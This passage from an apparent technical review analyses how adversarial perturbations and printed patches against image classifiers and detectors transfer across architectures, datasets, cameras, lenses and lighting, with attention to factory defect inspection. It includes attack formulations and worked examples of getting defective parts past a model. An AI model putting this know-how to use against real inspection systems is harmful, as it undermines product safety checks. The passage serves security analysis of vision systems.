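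Averaged over four datasets, attacks succeeded 88.11% of the time on the model used to compute them and 4.43% of the time on the other five. Surrogate and victim had trained on the same dataset each time, so a difference in data can't explain the drop. If a difference in data halved an attack's success, the rate would fall from 88% to 44% with matching architectures, which would show up in any experiment, but from 4.4% to 2.2% with different architectures, which could easily pass for chance. A researcher who saw only the 2.2% might conclude that different cameras or products had protected the victim, when the protection came almost entirely from the difference in architecture.

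Models with different architectures can also share components. The strongest transfer between two models, 26.59%, was from CPGNet to BGSNet, which use the same type of encoder (the part of a network that turns pixels into features). Transfer in the opposite direction was 12.76%, and the average over all other pairs was 3.3%. This fits the idea that sharing an encoder type helps an attacker, but Yu and colleagues present the pattern only as an association and didn't measure how similar the features were.

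The 4% is not a general estimate of how much a different architecture weakens an attack. The face detectors got 89.8% of images wrong under PGD perturbations computed on another architecture, although that attack allowed more than four times the change per pixel. Yu and colleagues warn that weak transfer does not prove security, because they didn't try methods that improve transfer or attacks that query the victim.

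### Hardened models and unfamiliar data

A factory might try to protect its model by adversarial training. *DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025) repeated the DUMB tests with nine ways of hardening a model, some of them based on ordinary noise instead of computed attacks. Including the unhardened versions, the study covered 240 models per task and about 130,000 tests. It measured how much hardening reduced an attack's success relative to its original value. In 20.53% of the assessments, the hardened model was more vulnerable than the ordinary one.

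The paper gives 32.00% for C4 and 28.70% for C8 as the highest failure rates, but these are each case's share of all failures. C4 and C8 also contain six times as many pairs of models as C1. Dividing each case's share of the failures by its share of the pairs, and multiplying by 20.53%, gives approximate rates that can be compared:

| Architecture and balance | Same data source | Different data source |
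|---|---|---|
| Both the same | 8% | 11% |
| Different balance only | 12% | 12% |
| Different architecture only | 27% | 24% |
| Both different | 26% | 24% |

A different data source hardly affected the failure rate, whereas a different architecture at least doubled it. Many of these failures were harmless. If hardening raises an attack's success from 2% to 3%, that counts as a 50% deterioration, and nearly three-quarters of the failures involved attacks that originally succeeded less than about 20% of the time. Averages over the tasks can also hide an effect of the data. In the task with men and women, hardening helped much less when the data source differed. Marchiori and colleagues found this pattern less clearly in the other two tasks.

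The limit is sharper for the face detectors, which adversarial training protected only on images from the dataset used for training. Training them on PGD images reduced the average success of the three attacks in C1 from 85.7% to 20.2%, but on images from the other dataset, success rose from 53.0% to 58.4%. Training on all three attacks, computed on all five models, reduced success to 5.2% on the training dataset but left it at 57.3% on the other. Ordinary errors don't obviously explain this, since the detectors' AUROC on unperturbed images from the other dataset rose slightly, from 79.8% to 82.9%. An operator who hardens a model with images from one station would be wise to test it again before using it at another.

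### How close these experiments come to a factory

The difference between Bing and Google images is a poor stand-in for the difference between two inspection stations. Each search engine returns pictures from thousands of cameras, with all kinds of lighting and backgrounds, so both collections cover much of the same range. The team describes removing duplicates only within each collection, so some pictures may be in both. A station photographs one product with one camera under one lamp, and the images from two stations may barely overlap. That should make transfer harder between factories than between the two web collections. But two stations may inspect parts made to the same drawing, which look far more alike than two cats do, and that should make transfer easier. The experiments don't show which effect is larger.

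The size of the target differs too. A cat usually fills much of a photograph, while a scratch may cover a few dozen pixels. In the DUMB tests, simple edits such as adding a black square beat computed attacks in 79 to 101 of 336 comparisons per task, mostly where the architectures differed. But a black square big enough to confuse a model would hide the part being inspected. The example square is 200 pixels wide in a 300 by 300 image, so it covers 44% of the picture. An operator would notice that at once, and an anomaly detector would probably reject the part.

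The medical findings on pre-trained networks are more likely to carry over to inspection, because inspection models use the same published networks as everyone else. Bortsova and colleagues advise developers of security-critical medical systems not to rely only on standard pre-trained networks and public datasets, and to keep the system's design secret. A factory already has private images, which should weaken an attacker's surrogate model, according to the medical results. Keeping the choice of network secret probably adds less protection, since an attacker can compute perturbations on several popular networks and try each one.

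## One perturbation reused on several datasets

An attacker who wants to hide a crack in the next casting can prepare a universal perturbation from earlier images. To compute one specifically for that casting's photograph, the attacker would have to wait until the camera had taken it. Several studies have tested whether universal perturbations still work on a dataset the attacker didn't use, but they used thermal images of people and everyday photographs, not factory images.

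### One pattern for many images

The attacks described so far maximise the loss on one image at a time. For a universal perturbation, the attacker maximises the average loss over N images x_i with correct labels y_i:

δ* = arg max (1/N) Σ L(f(x_i + δ), y_i), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The shared pattern can't raise the average loss on those N images more than the best separate perturbations do, and it can match them only if the images respond to the same changes.

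Suppose two defective parts each have a z of 0.30, so the model rejects both. For the first, as in the earlier three-pixel example, z changes by 0.05, −0.04 and 0.02 for each level added to the three pixels. For the second, the middle value is +0.04 instead. With a limit of 4 levels, a perturbation made separately for each part lowers its z by 0.44, and both pass. A shared pattern of (−4, +4, −4) still lowers z by 0.44 for the first part but by only 0.12 for the second, so the model still rejects the second part. If the shared pattern leaves the middle pixel unchanged, z falls by 0.28 for both parts, and neither passes.

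An attacker who physically alters the scene on a production line has to use the same pattern across parts, because a pattern on a fixture or lens cover must be in place before each part arrives.

A universal pattern may still depend on where the object is. In both thermal studies below, the software scales the patch to a quarter of a person's height and pastes it onto the person. To do the same on a production line, an attacker would have to know where a crack will appear.

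### A cold patch and four versions of CLIP

CLIP is a network trained to match images with text. It classifies an image by choosing the label whose text features are closest to the image's features. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, attacked four versions of CLIP that they had adapted to thermal images. Their patch is a grid of curved lines that appears cold in thermal images. A search procedure adjusted the lines to move the features of images of people as far as possible from where the model normally places them. The attack counted as successful if the model chose any of 79 labels other than "person".

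The team tuned a patch on one of five datasets and then applied it unchanged to the other four. The datasets are Infrared-COCO (synthetic thermal versions of everyday photographs), LSOTB-TIR (tracking sequences), LLVIP (night scenes), M3FD (complex backgrounds) and FLIR (driving scenes). The model stayed the same, so this is image-side transfer. Depending on the source dataset, the average success rate was 95.37–97.24% on OpenAI CLIP and 21.75–29.69% on OpenCLIP, but these averages include the source dataset. The table separates results on the source dataset from results on the other four, and adds a test in which the model changed instead of the dataset. All figures are success rates in percent.

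| Model used for tuning | Same dataset, same model | Other datasets, same model | Range of that average across sources | Same dataset, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 98.2 | 95.5 | 94.2–98.0 | 24.5 |
| OpenCLIP | 41.6 | 21.0 | 18.2–23.5 | 19.7 |
| Meta-CLIP | 46.7 | 29.4 | 16.9–50.8 | 8.4 |
| EVA-CLIP | 55.5 | 34.0 | 20.0–60.6 | 17.0 |

The choice of source dataset changed the average by about 4 to 5 points for OpenAI CLIP and OpenCLIP, while the two models differed from each other by more than 70 points. The source mattered much more for Meta-CLIP and EVA-CLIP. Patches tuned on LSOTB-TIR fooled them on more than half of the images in the other datasets, about three times as many as patches from the least effective source.

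OpenAI CLIP is more vulnerable to some cold patches than to others. On Infrared-COCO, three older designs fooled it on only 19–23% of images, and a randomly arranged grid fooled it on 5%. The search therefore seems to have found a specific weakness. If the model places people from all five datasets in the same region of its feature space, and the patch pushes them out in the same direction, changing the dataset would make little difference. Another model could arrange its features differently, which would explain why the same patches reached only 24.5% on the other three models. Hu and colleagues also suggest that differences in pre-training and feature geometry explain the gap, but they didn't measure the geometry.

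The patch was weak against OpenCLIP even on the dataset used to tune it, and changing the dataset halved its success. OpenCLIP patches tuned on any other dataset worked best on LLVIP. For example, the patch tuned on LSOTB-TIR fooled the model on 38.40% of LLVIP images but only 18.06% of LSOTB-TIR images.

The near-perfect results for OpenAI CLIP may overstate the patch's effect. The success formula counts every patched image that the model doesn't label "person", and the paper doesn't report how often the models also failed to label the transfer images "person" without a patch. Some results also appear to rest on very few images. On FLIR, OpenCLIP's transfer rates are 14.81%, 17.39%, 22.73% and 12.00%, which match 4 of 27, 4 of 23, 5 of 22 and 3 of 25 images.

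### Does weather explain the weak results on M3FD?

Largely the same team tested a related patch on object detectors in *Thermal Topology Collapse* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026). They trained nine pedestrian detectors on thermal images from an older FLIR dataset, FLIR v1.3. For each detector, they tuned one pattern of cold blocks with curved edges on that dataset and applied it to four others. They counted an attack as successful if the detector's confidence in a person it had originally found fell below 0.5.

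On M3FD, the attack success rate ranged from 9.17% for DETR to 76.15% for Mask R-CNN, and was also low for RetinaNet, at 17.52%. Hu and colleagues attribute the weaker results on M3FD to its more diverse weather and acquisition conditions. In another experiment, they tuned a new pattern for each detector on each dataset, which helps to test this explanation. The table gives the average success rate over the nine detectors.

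| Target dataset | Pattern tuned on the target (%) | Pattern tuned on FLIR v1.3 (%) | Loss from transfer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLIR v1.3 | 58.7 | 58.7 | – |
| FLIR v2 | 63.4 | 57.5 | 5.9 |
| LLVIP | 72.1 | 65.9 | 6.2 |
| MFNet | 77.9 | 75.2 | 2.7 |
| M3FD | 52.6 | 46.3 | 6.3 |

The loss from transfer on M3FD is almost the same as on LLVIP and FLIR v2, but unlike on those datasets, patterns tuned on M3FD's own images also do badly. This is clearest for RetinaNet, where the reused pattern's success rate was 44.30% on FLIR v1.3 and 17.52% on M3FD, but even a pattern tuned on M3FD reached only 20.44%. About 24 of the 27 points lost therefore have little to do with moving the pattern between datasets.

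Weather could still be why M3FD is a hard target, for example if fog reduces the contrast between a cold patch and a warm body. But the datasets also differ in cameras, scenes and people, and the paper doesn't report results for clear and bad weather separately, so the experiment can't show which of these differences matters.

Small differences in the table may also come from the search, which tried only about 550 candidate patterns for each combination of detector and dataset. With the detector YOLOX on LLVIP, the pattern tuned on LLVIP reached 53.47%, while the one from FLIR v1.3 reached 94.29%. A perfect search on LLVIP would have found a pattern at least as good as the one from FLIR v1.3.

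On LLVIP and MFNet, the imported patterns worked better on average than on their own source dataset. Hu and colleagues take the gains on MFNet as a sign that the patterns exploit features of warm bodies that the datasets share. A simpler explanation is that the detectors are less confident on unfamiliar images. If a detection needs at least 50% confidence to count, a patch must lower the confidence by more than 45 points when it starts at 95%, but by only a little more than 10 when it starts at 60%. The paper reports the detectors' accuracy without a patch only for FLIR v1.3, so its results can't rule this out.

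The patches may also transfer because much of their effect comes from covering part of the body. Against the detector YOLOv3, the success rate was 62.42% for the main method, 55.41% for a random search for a pattern, and 51.59% when the blocks were white instead of black. An attack that works by breaking up a person's outline shouldn't depend much on the details of one dataset.

### When the target matters more than the source

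Zeng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) also found large differences between targets in *VisualJevBench*, but with a different kind of attack. They tested Jev, a model that answers questions about an image with a probability, a choice, a score or a box. One of their attacks rotates, tilts or mirrors the whole image. They chose its settings on images from one of eight scenarios and applied them unchanged to the other seven. The attack's success rate counts only questions that Jev had answered correctly before it.

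Depending on the source scenario, the attack succeeded in 67.70–75.10% of cases on retail images and 19.80–21.00% on agricultural images. Changing the source moved the success rate by at most 7.4 points, while the lowest rate for retail was 46.7 points above the highest for agriculture. The source may have made little difference because the search chose similar angles in every scenario. The cause of the gap between retail and agriculture is unclear, since they differ in both their images and their questions.

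The task also made a large difference. When Zeng and colleagues used fixed settings on new images from familiar scenarios, the geometric attack succeeded on 70.40% of questions that asked for a box and 27.60% of yes-or-no questions. On a production line, a part that sits crooked in its fixture could have a similar effect without any computed pattern.

### A faint pattern for many models

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, set out to make one pattern that works across images, datasets, models and tasks. It covers the whole image and changes each colour value by at most 12 grey levels. Instead of using labels, the attacker minimises the similarity between the features of each image before and after the change:

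δ* = arg min (1/N) Σ sim(f(x_i + δ), f(x_i)), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The method uses a pool of CLIP models as surrogates. At each step, it favours the models that the current pattern fools least, along with some models it has rarely used. The team then tested the pattern on nine other CLIP models and eight image datasets. They define success as the relative loss of accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 20% counts as 75%. Average success rose from 48.4% with one surrogate to 69.2% with a pool of 16 and 75.6% with 64.

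Changing the source images had a much smaller effect. With 16 surrogates, average success was 69.2% with the pattern tuned on ImageNet and 65.4% with MSCOCO, another collection of everyday photographs. Huang and colleagues conclude that transfer doesn't depend on the choice of source dataset, but that may not hold for a narrow source, such as a thousand photographs of one bracket under one lamp.

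Results again varied widely by target. With 64 surrogates, success was 97.8% on the small everyday images of CIFAR-100 and 57.1% on STL10, which also shows everyday objects. On ImageNet, the source of the tuning images, it was 63.4%, the second-lowest of the eight targets. A pattern therefore doesn't necessarily work best on the kind of images used to make it.

Adversarial training protected two CLIP models against the faint pattern, which reduced their accuracy by only 13.4% and 6.6%. But a visible patch made with the same method reduced both models' accuracy by about 96%, so a model trained to resist faint patterns may have little protection against a sticker.

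### From people to defects

The main X-Transfer pattern pushes an image's features away from their original position in any direction. Against an anomaly detector such as PatchCore, this would probably move good parts away from the stored examples and cause false alarms. An attacker who wants defects to pass would instead need one pattern that brings the features of many different cracks closer to those of good metal. Huang and colleagues also made patterns that steer images towards a chosen text description, which suggests that a universal pattern can be aimed at a specific target. But PatchCore compares a part with a factory's own examples, not with text, and their experiment didn't include such a detector.

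The small size of some defects is another obstacle. *Thermal Topology Collapse* used only people more than 120 pixels tall, which makes the pattern at least 30 pixels wide. When volunteers wore real cold patches, the success rate fell from 100% at distances up to 6 metres to 85.29% at 8.4 metres, which the paper attributes to the person appearing smaller in the image. Some defects in M²AD cover only four pixels after resizing. If such a defect is two pixels high, a patch scaled in the same proportion would be half a pixel wide. A patch much larger than the defect would have the same drawback as the black square in the DUMB tests.

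The type of object matters even when the dataset and model stay the same. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* tested a separate patch for each of four Infrared-COCO categories on OpenAI CLIP. The success rate was 98.67% for dogs and 94.33% for people, but only 61.00% for cars and 56.00% for bicycles. The paper suggests that the patch covers less of the informative area on long or rigid objects. Because the rates vary this much among everyday objects, the rate for people is a poor basis for estimating the rate for scratches or bad welds.

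## An attack that works through one camera and not another

None of the inspection datasets described earlier changes only the camera. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, by Phan, Mannan and Heide, comes closest, although it used everyday photographs rather than images of factory parts. Every camera in the study fed the same classifier, and only the image processing or the lens differed. The attack made the classifier give a wrong answer on images from one camera without changing its answers on images from the others.

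The abstract of *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* reports a success rate of 92% for a chosen ISP and 90% for a chosen lens. These attacks were designed not to affect other cameras, so the results show that camera-specific attacks are possible, but not that ordinary attacks fail on other cameras. The paper tests ordinary attacks across cameras separately, with quite different results.

### How an ISP changes a pattern

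Demosaicing, the step that fills in missing colours, spreads a change over neighbouring pixels. In the simplest ISP in the study, each missing red value is the average of the nearest recorded ones. If an attacker raises one red sensor value by 8 levels, the finished image has a faint red spot three pixels wide, with the red channel raised by 8 at the centre, 4 at the four pixels beside it and 2 at the four diagonal ones.

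Denoising can erase an attack pattern. One of the study's ISPs uses a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, giving less weight to neighbours that are far away or very different in brightness. In this version, the weight falls noticeably once the brightness difference reaches about 35 of 255 levels. The filter therefore averages away most of a fine pattern of plus and minus 8 levels, but keeps the edge of a scratch 100 levels darker than the metal. A faint pattern made of larger blotches would also survive.

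Sharpening does the opposite, because it adds to each pixel some of the difference between that pixel and its surroundings. If it adds the whole difference, a dot 4 levels brighter than the metal becomes 8 levels brighter. Tone mapping, a brightness correction like the gamma curve described earlier, amplifies a pattern in shadows and weakens it in highlights. The team allowed changes to the raw values of up to 2,000 on a 16-bit scale, or 3% of the range. The gamma curve would turn a change of 2,000 into about 16 grey levels at 5% of full brightness and about 4 at 80%.

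ISPs differ in which of these steps they include, the order they apply them in and how strongly they apply them. In one picture, the ARM Mali C71, an ISP for cars, suppressed the perturbation in a black area, while the other ISPs did not. The C71 can also merge several exposures into one image, a step that *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026) exploits with pulsed light.

### Fooling one camera and sparing the others

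Suppose a model's defect score rises by 0.06 for each grey level of one pixel and by 0.02 for each grey level of the pixel next to it. Camera A delivers both values unchanged, while camera B smooths the image by replacing both with their average. Changing the pixels by −6 and +6 lowers the score by 0.24 through camera A but has no effect through camera B, because the changes average to zero. Changing them by +2 and −6 leaves the score through camera A unchanged, because the two effects cancel. Through camera B, both pixels fall by 2 and the score drops by 0.16. An attacker can therefore lower the score through either camera without changing it through the other, even though camera B only removes detail.

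With thousands of pixels, the attacker needs a search to find such combinations. Phan and colleagues minimise a loss with two parts:

L(f(x + δ), t) + Σ L(f_i(x + δ), f_i(x)), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the target camera's ISP followed by the classifier, f_i is the equivalent for each of the other cameras, and t is a wrong class chosen at random. The first part is small when the classifier outputs t for the target camera. The second part compares the classifier's outputs with and without the perturbation for each of the other cameras, and is smallest when they are identical, so it penalises a shift in confidence even if the label stays correct. The attack is a form of PGD that alternates between steps on the first and second parts for 30 rounds.

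### Why the attacker needs a copy of the camera

PGD needs the gradient through the ISP, but a hardware ISP outputs only finished images, not gradients. An attacker could estimate the gradient by making small changes and watching the output, but that takes a few thousand captures per image. Each capture took Phan and colleagues three seconds, so 3,000 would take two and a half hours. They instead trained a neural network to imitate each ISP, using 4,200 raw images and the finished versions that the real ISP made from them. The attacker computes the perturbation with this network and then tests it on the real ISP.

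The first stand-ins for the ISP produced images that looked right, but attacks computed with them often failed. A stand-in can closely match an ISP's output and still mispredict how that output responds to a small change in the input. Suppose the real ISP outputs 100 for raw values of both 100 and 102, because its denoising removes the difference. A stand-in that outputs 102 for the second value is off by only two levels, but an attacker using it would wrongly conclude that the change survives the ISP.

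To correct this, the team computed perturbations of various sizes for the images they planned to attack, ran the perturbed raw images through the real ISP, and trained the stand-in further on the results. According to the *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* supplement, this raised the success rate by more than 12% at every perturbation size tested. For up to 90% of the images, the classifier's confidence with the refined stand-in was within 0.1 of its confidence with the real ISP. The camera-specific attack depended on this step, because without it, even large perturbations didn't give a high success rate.

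The refinement also limits how far the results apply to a production line. The attacker can't compute the pattern without the classifier's weights, a copy of every camera involved, and the image to be attacked. The study doesn't test whether a pattern prepared on earlier images would work on the next casting.

### Four image processors

The team showed 1,000 ImageNet images on a monitor and photographed them with one camera. They added perturbations to the recorded raw files, so this part of the study models an attacker who can write to a file between the sensor and the ISP. They then ran each file separately through four ISPs. Two were hardware chips, the Movidius Myriad 2 and the ARM Mali C71. The other two were simple software versions, one that only balances the colours and demosaics and another that adds the bilateral filter. The classifier was a ResNet-101, which the team had trained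 further on ISP output so that it would recognise unperturbed images.

The table's rows show the ISP used to compute the attack, and its columns show the ISP used to test it. Each cell gives two success rates in percent, first for an ordinary attack, which ignores the other cameras, and then for the camera-specific attack.

| Computed for | Myriad 2 | Mali C71 | Demosaicing and filter | Demosaicing only |
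|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myriad 2 | 93.5 / 92.2 | 28.4 / 4.3 | 31.3 / 0.0 | 39.7 / 0.0 |
| Mali C71 | 34.3 / 4.8 | 94.4 / 93.8 | 14.5 / 0.0 | 18.7 / 0.0 |
| Demosaicing and filter | 29.8 / 4.7 | 18.9 / 4.5 | 97.3 / 97.3 | 94.3 / 0.0 |
| Demosaicing only | 25.2 / 4.8 | 23.3 / 4.2 | 40.4 / 0.0 | 98.2 / 98.2 |

The ordinary attack was much weaker on other ISPs but rarely became harmless. Its success rate there averaged 33%, or 28% excluding an outlier of 94.3%. Designing the camera-specific attack to spare other cameras lowered its success rate on the target camera by at most 1.3 points. So an attack may fail on a second camera because the attacker designed it to, though most attackers would have no reason to do that.

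The table uses two definitions of success. An attack counts as successful on the ISP it was computed for only if the classifier gives the chosen wrong answer, but on other ISPs any wrong answer counts. Changing the ISP therefore weakens the attack somewhat more than the figures show. The classifier's ordinary mistakes don't seem to inflate the transfer figures. It was right on 76.4% of ImageNet images, so the zeros in the table would be impossible unless the team counted only images it had recognised before the attack.

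Attacks transferred much better in one direction than the other between the two software ISPs. Perturbations computed with the filter worked without it 94.3% of the time, but those computed without the filter worked with it only 40.4% of the time. This is probably because a pattern strong enough to get through the filter still works when the filter is absent, while a pattern computed without the filter can rely on fine detail that the filter removes. However, more processing at the source doesn't guarantee transfer. The hardware chips process images more heavily than either software ISP, but attacks computed for them worked on the software versions only 14.5% to 39.7% of the time.

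Even when the label stayed correct on another ISP, the classifier's confidence often changed. In all but the same exceptional pair, an ordinary attack shifted it by more than 0.15 on 30% to 67% of the images. On an inspection line with a strict threshold, a shift that large could decide whether a borderline part passes.

Phan and colleagues also report a stricter measure, which counts an attack as successful only if it produces the chosen wrong answer on the target ISP and no noticeable change on any other. By this measure, the camera-specific attack succeeded on 87.6% to 92.1% of the images. In their conclusion, they claim more than 90% for both ISPs and lenses on this same measure, which they call the targeted success rate, but neither hardware chip reached 90%.

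### Two lenses

In the lens experiment, the team perturbed the picture on the monitor, so the pattern had to pass through the lens, the sensor and the ISP. They limited the perturbation to about 20 grey levels, which allowed for the contrast lost in that process. They used the same ISP, the Mali C71, with two lenses. One was a commercial Fujinon, and the other was a Cooke triplet, a classic three-element design that the team had made in plastic.

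| Attack | On the lens it was computed for (%) | On the other lens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Fujinon | 96.7 | 41.4 |
| Ordinary, Cooke triplet | 95.9 | 34.3 |
| Lens-specific, Fujinon | 90.7 | 4.5 |
| Lens-specific, Cooke triplet | 91.5 | 5.2 |

The patterns looked different for each lens, and Phan and colleagues think the patterns exploit levels of detail that one lens transmits better than the other. The two lenses are unusually different, as the triplet has twice the focal length of the Fujinon and less than half its field of view. Two lenses of the same model at neighbouring stations should be much more alike, so 34% to 41% may well be too low an estimate for them.

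Attacks that ignored the camera did far worse than attacks that modelled the wrong one. When the team computed perturbations directly for the classifier, displayed them and photographed them through the triplet, only 0.1% led to the chosen wrong answer, compared with up to 95% when the attack took the camera into account. The 0.1% doesn't include images that the classifier got wrong in some other way. That distinction doesn't apply to an inspection model that only passes or rejects parts, because each part has only one possible wrong answer.

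*STROKE* (2026) attacks everyday images by covering small parts of them, and counts any wrong answer as a success. Its success rate fell from 99% on the image files to 46% when a phone photographed the images from 20 cm away. The rate for IMPACT, an earlier method, fell from 85% to 52%, so STROKE did better on the files but worse through the camera. This test was preliminary and used only one phone, but it suggests that attacks shouldn't be ranked by their results on files alone.

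A camera can also amplify a perturbation beyond the limit a model was built to resist. Phan and colleagues attacked a classifier that had built-in denoising and had been trained on perturbed images. Changes of up to 16 grey levels on the monitor succeeded in up to 58.2% of cases, whereas the classifier's developers had reported 26.6%. The lens and ISP had amplified some of the changes beyond 16 levels before they reached the classifier.

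### One patch for six cameras

*ISPCloak* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes later ISP-aware attacks that target a particular camera from those meant to work on any camera. The second group matters more for a factory. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) report the most informative test in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*. They printed patches meant to hide a person from the object detector YOLOv5, and used two ordinary cameras and four phones to photograph someone carrying them.

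CAP also uses a learned stand-in for the ISP, but to make a patch that works through different cameras. The stand-in has six adjustable settings for colour, tone and denoising. The software improves the patch for 20 steps, then spends 20 steps looking for settings that make it fail, and repeats this cycle. A patch that withstands this search should depend less on any one camera. The table gives success rates in percent, with 20 photographs per camera and patch, so each photograph counts for 5 percentage points.

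| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch (2019) | 20 | 35 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| T-SEA (2023) | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CAP without a camera model | 55 | 70 | 60 | 75 | 85 | 75 |
| CAP with random camera settings | 75 | 65 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 50 |
| Full CAP | 95 | 95 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 95 |

AdvPatch worked on seven of the 20 Canon photographs and none of the iPhone ones, which agrees with the finding that cameras matter. But the design of the patch made a bigger difference than the camera did: CAP without a camera model had an average success rate of 70%, compared with 17.5% for AdvPatch. Adding random camera settings to CAP didn't help (68.3%), but searching for the most harmful settings raised the average to 95.8%. All the patches were computed digitally, with no source camera, so this test can't show how much less effective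 a patch becomes when it moves from one camera to another.

ISP processing mostly strengthened the attacks in Wei and colleagues' simulations, although they write that it weakens them. They tested eight patches under four simulated ISPs, and in 31 of the 32 combinations the success rate was higher than without the ISP. Some of the increase may come from ordinary misses, because the success rate of a random-noise patch also rose, from 7.3% to as much as 14.9%. But AdvPatch's lead over random noise grew under all four ISPs. JPEG compression, tested as a defence, had a similar effect on the real photographs, raising the success rate of CAP without a camera model from 70.0% to 90.8%.

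Adversarial training, by contrast, almost eliminated the attack. However, the detectors trained this way found people with patches more accurately than people without them (an average precision of 96.3% compared with 84.6% in one case), so they may have learned to treat the patch itself as a sign of a person. Some of the protection may therefore not extend to patches that look different.

### Camera processing as a defence

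In *All You Need is RAW*, Zhang, Dong and Heide (2021) use the image signal processor (ISP) to remove perturbations. A network estimates the raw version of a possibly perturbed image. A learned ISP and a conventional one each turn that estimate into a new image, and the model receives a weighted average of the two. The networks train on ordinary photographs, without perturbed examples. Zhang and colleagues report that, on everyday photographs, the method outperformed earlier ways of cleaning images.

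The defence includes the conventional ISP partly because it provides no gradients, which is supposed to stop an attacker who knows how the defence works. The refined stand-ins weaken that argument, since attacks that used them succeeded against sealed chips over 90% of the time. In a factory, a network trained on everyday photographs might also smooth away a hairline crack along with the perturbation.

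Some developers want to remove the ISP instead. *ILLRAW* (2026) argues for training object detectors directly on raw images, and *RAWild* (2026) proposes a raw-image detector that works with different sensors. Neither paper studies attacks. Without an ISP, an attacker would have one less processing stage to model, and that stage could no longer disrupt the adversarial pattern.

### From car cameras to inspection cameras

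*Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* uses a FLIR Blackfly S camera and a Fujinon lens, both from ranges sold for machine vision. The image-processing chips are the part of the experiment least like a factory setup. They are built for cars and other mobile systems, and they merge exposures, brighten shadows, remove noise or sharpen edges. A monochrome inspection camera may skip most of these steps.

The demosaicing-only ISP is the nearest match to such a camera. Ordinary attacks computed for the two hardware chips worked on it 39.7% and 18.7% of the time. Those rates are a rough guide to what might happen if an attacker tuned a perturbation on a phone or car camera and used it on a lightly processed inspection image. The study has no pair of lightly processed cameras from different makers. Transfer between those should be easier, because only the lens, noise, brightness and any leftover settings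 would differ. If only one station has sharpening or noise removal switched on, the direction of transfer could matter a great deal, judging by the 94.3% and 40.4% for the two software ISPs.

A new camera also rarely sits exactly where the old one did. *CAPAA* (2025), which studies attacks that project patterns onto objects, notes that even a small change in the camera's position can greatly weaken them. Phan and colleagues kept the camera on a tripod, centred on a flat monitor, so their figures don't reflect this loss or the shifting highlights on a real metal part.

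## Printed patches under changed light, position and background

The pattern on a printed patch, whether stuck on a part or on the fixture behind it, stays the same when the lamp fades or the next part sits at an angle. Experiments on how such changes affect printed patches have used cups, road signs and cars, not factory parts. Several also compare printed patches with simulated ones, because attackers usually design patches in simulation and researchers often test them there too.

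### Expectation over transformation

A perturbation computed for a single image often stops working when the viewing angle changes slightly. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the usual remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises the average result over many simulated views:

x_adv = arg max E_t [ log P(w | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ], over all x′

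Here t is one simulated view, such as a rotation combined with dimmer light, and E_t is the average over the range of views the attacker chose. P is the probability the model gives to the wrong answer w, d measures how visible the change is, and λ sets how much visibility counts. At each step, the attacker draws a few random views, computes the gradient through each and averages the results.

A pattern that works in several views is usually weaker in each one than a pattern made for that view alone. Suppose the part in the earlier three-pixel example sometimes arrives turned, so that the first two pixels of the pattern swap places in the image. The pattern (−4, +4, −4) lowers z by 0.44 in the original position but raises it by 0.28 when the part is turned. EOT would produce (−4, −4, −4), which lowers z by 0.12 in both positions. Since z starts at 0.30, the model still rejects the part. To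 get it accepted in both positions, the attacker would have to change each pixel by about 10 levels, compared with 3 for the original position alone. Athalye and colleagues report that a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation.

Athalye and colleagues tested Expectation Over Transformation (EOT) on two 3D-printed objects, photographing each 100 times from various viewpoints. The classifier called a turtle a rifle in 82% of the photographs and recognised it in 2%. It called a baseball an espresso in 59% and recognised it in 10%. EOT's simulated views included camera noise, changes in lighting and random colour errors from the printer. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that these simulations only approximate reality, since capturing the true range of views would require a perfect model of the physics.

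### One indoor scene and a coloured lamp

Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, tested that approximation one factor at a time. They set up a scene with a bottle, a cup, a potted plant, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person, and compared patches printed on ordinary paper with digital copies pasted into photographs of the scene. A "global" patch, made for the detector YOLOv3, is meant to suppress detections without covering any object, while a "local" patch, made for YOLOv5, has to overlap the object it hides.

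A colour-adjustable lamp changed the hue, and the brightness of the room ranged from 4 to 61 lux. The camera's exposure time was fixed, so bright light could saturate the image. The team used one webcam for most tests and repeated the brightness and hue tests with a second, but the paper doesn't discuss how the two cameras' results differed. The table shows the results for the global patch.

| Change | Printed patch | Digital patch |
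|---|---|---|
| Tilt away from the camera | Works up to about 40° | Works up to about 40°, with a stronger effect |
| Rotation within the image plane | Loses its effect beyond about 20° | Loses its effect beyond about 20° |
| Larger patch | More effective | More effective, with a stronger effect overall |
| Dimmer light | Little change | Little change |
| Brighter light | Fails once the image saturates | Little change |
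| Lamp hue | Fails between about 200° and 300° | Slightly disturbed between about 150° and 200° |

The simulation predicted the effect of geometry fairly well but was much less accurate for light, even though brightness is one of the easiest changes to simulate. In a photograph, the printed patch had paler colours and softer edges than the original file. It therefore started with less contrast than the digital patch and had less to lose, which may partly explain the inaccuracy.

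With the local patch, brighter light didn't always help the detector. YOLOv5's confidence fell from 0.63 at 4 lux to 0.01 at 61 lux when the patch was on the picture of the person, but rose from 0 at 6 lux to 0.71 at 61 lux when it was on the tennis racket. Schack and colleagues suggest that most objects with the local patch had fewer bright spots, and therefore less saturation. But for this patch, they give the confidence without an attack only in normal light, so the picture of the person may have become harder to recognise in bright light even without the patch.

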